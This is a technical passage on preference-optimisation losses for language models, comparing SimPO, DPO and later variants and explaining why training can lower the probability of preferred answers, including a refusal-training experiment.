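$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - g)\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right],$$

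and the pair's weight is σ(γ − *g*). The table compares γ = 0 with γ = 1.6, a value that Meng and colleagues used together with β = 2.

| | Score gap | Loss, γ = 0 | Weight, γ = 0 | Loss, γ = 1.6 | Weight, γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer preferred | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Labels swapped | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3.63 | 0.97 |
| Correct answer preferred, summed scores | −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 11.60 | 1.00 |

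The margin more than triples the weight of the pair the model already orders correctly but raises the weight of the swapped pair by only a tenth. At the start of training, DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5, whereas SimPO weights them differently because its score doesn't measure change from the starting model.

The last row uses summed log-probabilities with the same β. The model now appears to be badly wrong about a pair that it orders correctly by average log-probability per token, and γ makes no difference to the weight.

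### What the ablations found

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in two kinds of setting. In the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on public chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the "Instruct" settings, they started from the developer's chat model and had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a small reward model, then chose the best and worst answers to form a pair.

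They removed length normalisation and the margin separately, using the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
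| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, the models produced long, repetitive text, and their length-controlled win rates fell well below DPO's. Their AlpacaEval answers were 26% longer in the Base setting, but in the Instruct setting they were 6% shorter and still much worse, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in quality.

The model trained on sums also learned little from pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, and still tended to give the rejected answer a higher average log-probability. Such pairs often start with a positive summed gap, as the Canberra pair would if its labels were swapped, so the loss gives them little weight.

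Setting γ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by 4.7 points in the Base setting but only 1.2 points in the Instruct setting. The tuned γ was 1.6 in Base and 0.3 in Instruct, so removing it was a smaller change in Instruct. The raw win rates of these SimPO models have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the 1.2-point drop is hard to distinguish from noise.

The most informative experiment varied the margin γ. As γ increased, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the length-controlled win rate rose at first and then fell. Past a certain point, a larger margin made the model write worse answers even though it still improved at recognising the preferred answer in a pair.

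A larger γ also widened the spread of score gaps and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but they left this for later work. Ranking accuracy is a poor guide for choosing γ, because relying on it would have meant picking the largest value they tried. A developer instead has to generate answers with each candidate setting and have them judged.

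### The benchmark scores of 2024

SimPO's original scores are now of historical interest. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's in the four main settings, which used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A SimPO-trained Gemma-2-9B reached 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, but this gap reflects the benchmark more than the models' relative quality. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, the same Gemma model ranked 25th in September 2024, up from 36th before SimPO training. It did rank first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

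The hyperparameter search also favoured SimPO. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but their search ranges contain 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO, with the same four learning rates for both.

The chat scores also did not reflect a drop in mathematics performance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO training and to 49.8% after DPO. A later SimPO version trained with better preference labels scored 55.7%, and adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss raised this to 64.1%.

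### Why γ means nothing without β

Dividing γ by β gives the target margin in average log-probability. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the target is 0.8, so the typical token of the preferred answer should be e<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 2.2, times as probable as that of the rejected one. The table applies this conversion to Meng and colleagues' settings. The last row shows the later version, in which they replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model.

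| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Required probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral, Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3, Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3, Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3, Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The last row has by far the largest γ and the second-smallest requirement. The best values still differ by a factor of almost seven after dividing by β, so this conversion does not yield a setting that works everywhere.

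Besides affecting the ratio γ/β, β controls how quickly a pair loses influence. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes β as a filter on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap. With γ set to zero, the gradient with respect to the average log-probability gap *d* has size βσ(−β*d*). At *d* = 0.5, doubling β from 5 to 10 reduces this size from 0.38 to 0.07. At *d* = −0.5, where the model ranks the pair incorrectly, the same change raises it from 4.6 to 9.9. A developer therefore can't use β to adjust the influence of correctly ranked pairs without also changing that of incorrectly ranked ones.

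The right target also depends on how the gaps in a dataset are distributed. A target of 0.3 is out of reach for nearly every pair if most gaps are below 0.1, but many pairs already meet it if gaps often exceed 1. To show this, Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two kinds of data. On pairs with small gaps, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with large gaps, the same change reduced the win rate from 31.5% to 30.2%.

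But β was 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the target margin in average log-probability fell from 3 to 0.5 on the small-gap data and only from 0.6 to 0.1 on the large-gap data. A target of 3 requires the preferred answer's typical token to be 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, which might ruin a model on any dataset. The experiment shows that γ can be misleading when reported without β, but it doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of β.

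Fan and colleagues also argue that γ stands in for the reference gap in DPO. The two would occupy the same place in the formula if DPO used average log-probabilities. However, the reference gap varies from pair to pair, and they measured a median of about zero in all four of their main datasets. A fixed positive γ is therefore larger than the gap the starting model provides on most pairs, rather than an estimate of the typical gap.

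### ξ-DPO: a margin on a ratio

Fan and colleagues' remedy is to measure the gap as a fraction. Writing *a* for an answer's average log-probability, they define

$$r = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad L_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \left[\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi - r)\right]^2.$$

Both averages are negative or zero, so *r* always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both averages by β would leave *r* unchanged, so β drops out of the loss. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so the gradient of *r* differs from that of SimPO's score gap only in size.

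LeakyReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The loss is therefore the squared shortfall from the target margin ξ and is almost zero once a pair exceeds the target, which makes it close to a squared hinge loss. Fan and colleagues present it as an equivalent transformation of SimPO's objective, but SimPO's logistic loss keeps decreasing as the gap widens, whereas this one weakly penalizes gaps wider than ξ.

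The Canberra pair has a ratio of 1/2 = 0.5. With ξ = 0.35, it exceeds the target and has almost no influence. With ξ = 0.9, it falls short by 0.4, and its loss is 0.16. If the two averages were −3 and −4 instead, the gap used by SimPO would be the same, but the ratio would be only 0.14. ξ-DPO therefore requires a wider gap when both answers are improbable.

With an ordinary squared error, which has no cut-off and pulls wide gaps back towards the target, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. Replacing LeakyReLU with a function that is exactly zero beyond the target gave 57.2%, so the small pull that LeakyReLU leaves there makes little difference.

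#### Choosing ξ from the data

A developer sets ξ by computing *r* for every training pair with the starting model and taking a high percentile of the values. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for "low-gap" data, which they expect from a strong reward model that can separate answers of similar quality. They use the 99.9th for "high-gap" data from a weaker reward model. The resulting values of ξ were 0.35 and 0.28 for two datasets labelled by ArmoRM, and 0.90 and 0.45 for two labelled by a weaker model.

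This rule replaces a grid search with one calculation, but the choice of percentile still strongly affects the win rate. On the ArmoRM-labelled Llama 3 data, moving from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began repeating itself. On the weaker labels for Mistral, choosing too low a percentile cut it from 33.2% to 29.3%.

A developer can't choose the percentile from the gaps alone. The two Llama 3 datasets have almost the same gap distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35, and the supposedly low-gap dataset has the slightly wider one. The developer also has to know how good the reward model was. Fan and colleagues list both percentiles as the search range for their method, so the rule may partly reflect what worked on these datasets.

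ξ-DPO with the recommended percentiles beat SimPO in all four settings, by 1.9 to 3.3 points of length-controlled win rate. AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO with a separate margin for each pair, did better on the ArmoRM-labelled Llama 3 data, at 58.7%.

Fan and colleagues also tested the methods on writing database queries, which needs no judge because the score is the share of queries that return the right result. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 68.7% with SimPO and 69.0% with ξ-DPO. SimPO almost matched ξ-DPO using its original settings, which were not retuned for this task.

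### SimPO against DPO in later comparisons

Several later papers trained models with both SimPO and DPO on the preference data that Meng and colleagues released. They include the papers by Fan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). Khorasani and colleagues used HelpSteer3, which has human labels. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, with SimPO's before DPO's.

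| Source | Model and labels | Length-controlled: SimPO / DPO | Raw: SimPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 43.8 / 40.2 | 38.0 / 38.1 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mistral-7B, PairRM | 30.2 / 20.3 | 32.1 / 17.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 55.6 / 51.9 | 49.6 / 50.8 |
| Fan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 72.4 / 70.4 | 65.0 / 66.9 |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 44.0 / 41.8 | 37.7 / 39.5 |
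| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 73.1 / 66.9 | 66.1 / 70.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 25.9 / 25.1 | 23.5 / 24.6 |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, human | 15.3 / 16.4 | – |

SimPO leads on length-controlled win rate in seven of the eight rows, but DPO has the higher raw win rate in six of the seven rows that report it. Most of SimPO's advantage therefore appears only after correcting for length. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, SimPO's answers were about 8% shorter than DPO's. Producing equally good answers in fewer words is a benefit, but a smaller one than the original results suggested.

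A different method leads in each of the last two rows, but the leads of 0.8 and 1.1 points are too small to mean much. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated SimPO's recipe on the ArmoRM-labelled Llama 3 data and got 51.9%, compared with 53.7% in the original paper, so rerunning the same method can change its score by more than either lead.

The absolute scores also can't be compared, because the set-ups differ. Before any preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% in Meng and colleagues' evaluation and 13.5% in Yang and colleagues', so the evaluation must have changed. Khorasani and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and a different version of Llama. They chose SimPO's settings by testing eight combinations on a one-billion-parameter model, and the chosen settings may not have been the best for the larger model. The selected β of 2.5 and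 γ of 1.375 are almost identical to the original settings for Llama 3, even though the data was new.

Changing the judge and prompts can change whether SimPO or DPO scores higher, even when the models stay fixed. A reward model preferred the answers of Khorasani and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter SimPO policy to DPO's on 58.9% of HelpSteer3 prompts, but the same policy scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated Meng and colleagues' released Llama-3-8B Base models on two newer Arena-Hard set-ups. SimPO scored 20.1% to DPO's 16.3% on one and 1.8% to DPO's 2.3% on the other. On both, it scored below the model before preference training.

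An easy baseline can hide a difference between methods. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compared Mistral-7B models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 92.4% and SimPO had 91.5%, which left little room for either method to score much higher than the other.

None of these comparisons isolates the margin, because moving from DPO to SimPO changes the score, the reference model and the target at once. The direct evidence for a fixed γ is still the original ablation, where the margin helped clearly in one setting and only slightly in the other.

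## Why training can make the preferred answer less likely

In SimPO's ablations, a larger γ lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers while improving their ranking. DPO and many related losses can do the same. Like the hinge losses that Cho criticised, they depend only on the score gap, which also grows when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's score falls faster. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains why gradient descent so often makes both less likely.

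### One training step on one pair

Write *G*<sub>w</sub> and *G*<sub>l</sub> for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Each is the direction in parameter space that raises that log-probability fastest. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by *C*(*G*<sub>w</sub> − *G*<sub>l</sub>), where *C* is the learning rate times β times the pair's gradient weight. A small step changes any log-probability by roughly the inner product of the step with that log-probability's gradient, so

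$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\left(\|G_w\|^2 - \langle G_w, G_l\rangle\right),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\left(\langle G_w, G_l\rangle - \|G_l\|^2\right).$$

The inner product appears in both lines. It is positive when raising one answer's probability also tends to raise the other's. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting link gradient entanglement. Suppose the squared norms are 1 for the preferred answer and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 1.5. In units of *C*, the preferred log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The gap grows by 2, but both answers become less likely.

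Subtracting the second line from the first gives *C*‖*G*<sub>w</sub> − *G*<sub>l</sub>‖², which is never negative, so to first order the gap never shrinks. The individual answers can move in three ways:

| Squared norms (preferred, rejected) | Inner product | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 1, 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 4, 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

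The last row is a problem for safety training, where the rejected answer may be harmful and still becomes more likely.

Both answers become less likely only if their gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues often found that it was. Training may lengthen it further, because unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients and each step makes the rejected answer less likely. When the researchers trained two models on Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities rose overall for Mistral-7B and fell for Llama-3-8B, although the gap between them grew in each case.

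### Why similar answers move together

An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner product of two answers' gradients is the sum of the inner products over all pairs of tokens, one from each answer. When both answers contain the same token in a similar context, that token's two gradients are nearly parallel.

In this example, the preferred answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". The model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative", and all other words count as a single alternative. The gradients of the log-probability of "sentiment" with respect to the two logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) are (0.1, −0.1) in the preferred answer and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. If both contexts share these logits, the squared norms are 0.02 and 0.32 and the inner product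 is 0.08. The log-probability of "sentiment" therefore changes by 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06 in the preferred answer and by 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24 in the rejected one. The word becomes less likely in both because the downward push from the rejected answer is stronger than the upward push from the preferred one.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general version for answers that differ in one token. They assume that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the preferred token than after the rejected one. Training then leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, makes the preferred token more likely, and makes every later token less likely. The total fall in likelihood is larger when the shared ending is longer.

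In a test of this, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The log-probability of the preferred answer rose when answers were one word long. It fell when answers took the form "Positive sentiment." and fell further with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients of some tokens shared by both answers had a cosine similarity close to 1.

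In the runs with shared endings, the preferred answer's probability fell even though the whole-answer gradients met the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. Interference between pairs could also contribute, since "Positive" is the preferred answer for some tweets and the rejected one for others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this kind of effect between related answers "semantic spillover" and suggests that it can cause probabilities to fall.

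### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

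| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Yuan and colleagues proved that training should raise the probability of a one-token preferred answer, but their proof assumes that only the last layer learns. Razin and colleagues also let training change the hidden state, the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state and that token's own vector. Training moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that direction.

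A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose each token's vector is a single number measuring negativity, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and their probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, away from negativity. To first order, the log-probabilities change by about −0.28 for "No", −0.53 for "Never" and +0.73 for "Yes", so "No" gains on "Never" but both lose probability to "Yes".

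A second mechanism, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect, favours whichever output was already most likely. Lowering one output's probability raises the logits of all other outputs in proportion to their current probabilities. If four outputs have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last one, their log-probabilities change to first order by +0.17, −0.33, −0.44 and −1.52 per unit of step size. Only the most likely output gains probability. The less likely the rejected output already is, the stronger the effect. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly concludes that DPO can move probability to outputs outside the pair, particularly those that began with a high probability.

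*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model, after DPO training on Anthropic's dialogues. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of the rejected answers fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

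Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, similar in the way "No" and "Never" are. After DPO training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. The data didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

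To find the pairs responsible, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where *H* is the sum of the model's hidden states over an answer. It has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to fall, with hidden states in place of gradients. In tests on subsets of 512 pairs, a higher score always went with a larger fall, and preferred answers in the lowest-scoring subsets rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. Sharing words is therefore a rougher guide than the simple examples suggest.

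Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding a likelihood term also prevented it, though filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. But filtering discards most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps pairs with similar likelihoods but takes no gradient of a preference loss on them. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update.

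### When a falling probability is harmless

The preferred answer's probability should sometimes fall. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the reference model is e<sup>r/β</sup>/*Z*(*x*), so the answer becomes less likely whenever its reward *r* is below β log *Z*(*x*). The better of two poor answers should lose probability to good answers outside the pair. A long answer can also lose probability to paraphrases of itself, which doesn't change the substance of what users see.

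A fall in the preferred answer's probability is more worrying when the model should reproduce that answer. Yuan and colleagues cite answers from a stronger model and human solutions to mathematics or coding problems as examples. The fall is also dangerous when the likely alternatives are harmful, as in the refusal experiment. For general chat, Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's good results that displacement is often benign.

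The length of training matters too. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch (one pass through the data), 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch, so the early drop in likelihood did no visible damage, but the win rate fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. Overfitting could have caused both the later drop in likelihood and the lower win rates, so the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

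The proposed loss, SquaredPO, increases β for an answer as the answer's probability drops below the reference model's. The probability of preferred answers still fell, but the drop was smaller, and the win rate was 51.0% after four epochs.

### Likelihood terms and DPO-Positive

Several remedies give the two gradients different weights. If a step moves the parameters by *d*<sub>w</sub>*G*<sub>w</sub> − *d*<sub>l</sub>*G*<sub>l</sub>, the preferred answer rises when

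$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} > \frac{\langle G_w, G_l\rangle}{\|G_w\|^2}.$$

In the example with squared norms of 1 and 4, the preferred answer becomes more likely only if the ratio is above 1.5. Above about 2.67, the rejected answer becomes more likely too. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm, which gives a ratio of 2 here, so the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

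A likelihood term like SLiC's increases *d*<sub>w</sub> when it is applied to the preferred answer. In Yuan and colleagues' Mistral runs, preferred answers became more likely under all four losses that include a term to keep them likely: SLiC-HF, RRHF, Contrastive Preference Optimization and DPO-Positive. Under SimPO and IPO, the average log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell.

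The weight of the likelihood term is hard to choose. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that with β = 0.1 and a likelihood weight of 1, the likelihood term pushes the preferred answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push also shrinks as the gap grows, while the likelihood term's stays constant, so training increasingly resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. With *s* for the implicit reward,

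$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(s_w - s_l - \lambda\max(0, -s_w)\bigr).$$

The penalty takes the place of a target margin in the loss, so the required gap widens as the preferred answer's probability falls. With β = 0.1 and λ = 50, halving that probability raises the target by about 3.5. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set λ between 5 and 500. While the penalty is active, *d*<sub>w</sub>/*d*<sub>l</sub> is 1 + λ, far above 2.67. In the example, both answers would become more likely until the preferred one returned to its reference probability and the penalty switched off. DPO-Positive thus protects the preferred answer from becoming less likely, but doesn't necessarily make it more likely than before.

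Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still approach its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, regardless of the preferred answer's probability. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture, λπ<sub>θ</sub> + (1 − λ)π<sub>ref</sub>. The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, which limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can widen the gap. If the pair's loss never rises during training, the preferred answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, or at least half when λ = 0.5.

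### Limiting the push on the rejected answer

Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the downward push on the rejected answer once it is already improbable. Their loss, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-probability ratio by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the answer's typical token probability drops below 0.1. They compared it on Pythia-410M with other losses, including DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term for all pairs, and Cal-DPO, which adds a fixed target for the implicit rewards. The table shows the changes in log-probability.

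| Method | Score gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The two methods that produced the largest gaps between preferred and rejected answers also lowered the likelihood of preferred and unrelated answers the most. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same gap, but preferred answers became less likely with one method and more likely with the other, so the gap alone doesn't show whether training made preferred answers more likely.

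### PRO and the missing regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the small number of answers on which DPO computes its loss. They show that, averaged over all possible pairs, DPO has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[a(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(s(y_1)-s(y_2))\right)\right],$$

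where *a*(*y*) is the probability that people prefer *y* to another answer, minus one half. The first part raises good answers and lowers bad ones individually. The second is a regulariser that compares a fair coin with the model's predicted preference, and it is smallest when all answers have the same implicit reward.

The regulariser needs no preference labels, so it could cover every possible answer. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the two answers in each pair, and adding the same amount to both implicit rewards leaves it unchanged. PRO (Proximalized Preference Optimization) extends it to all the other answers by treating them as one combined answer, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers. For preference pairs, this is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons in which each labelled answer ties with the combined one.

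Any single long answer has a tiny probability, so the combined answer holds nearly all the probability under both models, and its implicit reward stays close to zero. The ties therefore pull each labelled answer towards its reference probability, while the real comparison pushes the preferred answer above that level and the rejected one below it. PRO does not control how probability moves within the combined answer. For example, a shift from unlabelled refusals to unlabelled harmful answers would leave the combined answer's total probability unchanged. Guo and colleagues consider this a smaller problem because most unlabelled answers start out very unlikely.

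On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while both stayed stable under PRO. For Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback with the best β for each method, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2% with PRO and 18.4% with DPO. The raw win rates were almost equal, at 19.6% for PRO and 19.8% for DPO. The largest difference was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2.

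### SLIME's two margins

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine protection for both answers with a margin loss that switches off. SLIME has no reference model. Its first term is a likelihood term on the preferred answer with a weight of 0.1. A second term penalises very low token probabilities in the rejected answer, since a bad answer may still contain good grammar and valid reasoning steps. The third acts on the gap *d* between the two average log-probabilities:

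$$L_{\text{dist}} = \max(0,\; m_h - d)\;\sigma\bigl(-\kappa(d - m_s)\bigr).$$

The margin term is zero once the gap exceeds the hard margin *m*<sub>h</sub>, which is 1.5. A sigmoid centered on the soft margin *m*<sub>s</sub> = 1, with κ = 2.5, reduces the push as the gap approaches the hard margin. The pair's weight is about 1.19 at a gap of 0, 0.81 at 1 and 0.22 just below 1.5. With the published settings, when a rejected token's probability reaches about 1.5%, the penalty pushes it up as hard as the margin term pushes it down at its strongest.

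| Model | MT-Bench: DPO / SimPO / SLIME | Arena-Hard: DPO / SimPO / SLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 / 4.22 / 5.49 | 11.1 / 7.6 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 / 5.72 / 5.93 | 39.0 / 25.8 / 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 / 5.03 / 6.15 | 11.8 / 0.7 / 13.1 |

SLIME led on MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, but its Arena-Hard results were close to DPO's. SimPO's collapse on Gemma may be due to its settings, since Afanasyev and Iov used the same γ, 0.2, for all three models. They attribute the collapse to falling probabilities, but infer this from benchmark scores.

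The ablation on Gemma suggests that the likelihood term matters more than either margin. Removing it lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, whereas removing the soft margin lowered it to 5.80 and removing the hard margin lowered it to 5.90.

### What a larger target margin does

A constant target margin affects the one-step equations only through *C*, so it makes the step larger without changing whether either answer rises or falls. With β = 1 and a gap of 2, adding a margin of 1 to the logistic loss raises the pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.27. In the example where both answers fall, the margin changes the preferred answer's step from −0.06 to −0.13 and the rejected answer's from −0.30 to −0.67, in units of the learning rate. When the preferred answer is rising, the margin makes it rise faster.

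Over a whole run, the margin also determines how long the loss keeps widening the gap. In the example, the preferred answer loses 0.25 units of log-probability for each unit the gap grows. If that ratio held, raising a hinge loss's target by 4 would make the preferred answer e times less likely. The ratio probably rises as training continues, because squeezing gets worse as the rejected answer becomes less likely. In Mouiche and Bahi's results, DPO's gap was 1.7 times IPO's, but its preferred answers fell by more than 12 times as much. The two losses differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

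A larger margin can also cancel the protection a likelihood term provides, so a developer who raises the margin may have to raise the likelihood weight too. If the pair's weight is *w* and the likelihood term's is λ, the ratio *d*<sub>w</sub>/*d*<sub>l</sub> is 1 + λ/*w*. To reach the required 1.5 in the example, λ must be at least 0.06 without the margin and 0.13 with it.

The preferred answer is most at risk of becoming less likely when the two answers in a pair are similar. Their gradients nearly cancel, so the gap between them grows slowly and stays below a fixed target longest. Two refusals of the same request might need many steps to reach a gap that a refusal and a harmful answer reach quickly, and each of those steps can move probability to something worse. A margin based on the strength of the preference would set a smaller target for these near ties.

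## Margins and weights computed from model scores

Strength-based margins, as in ODPO and UNM-DPO, need a strength rating for every preference, but many datasets record only which answer won. A model's scores can be computed for every pair. AMaPO and MADPO use such scores to give a stronger training signal on pairs that a model barely separates, where a margin based on strength ratings would often give a weaker one.

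### AMaPO

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that existing losses give some pairs the wrong weight in the gradient. A pair that the model orders correctly, but by less than the target margin, still gets a large weight, which they call overfitting. A pair that the model orders incorrectly gets a small weight if its target margin is even lower than its current margin, which they call underfitting. DPO can do both, because its reference gap may be far above or far below zero. SimPO's fixed positive margin prevents only underfitting. Both terms here describe a pair's weight at one moment in training, rather than the usual error on training or unseen data.

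Their remedy keeps SimPO's score and computes a new margin for every pair in every batch. With *g* for the pair's score gap, and μ and *d* for the mean and standard deviation of the gaps in the batch, the margin is

$$a = \max\left(0,\; \mu\,\frac{\mu - g}{d}\right), \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = 0,\\ \beta e^{a} & \text{if } a > 0.\end{cases}$$

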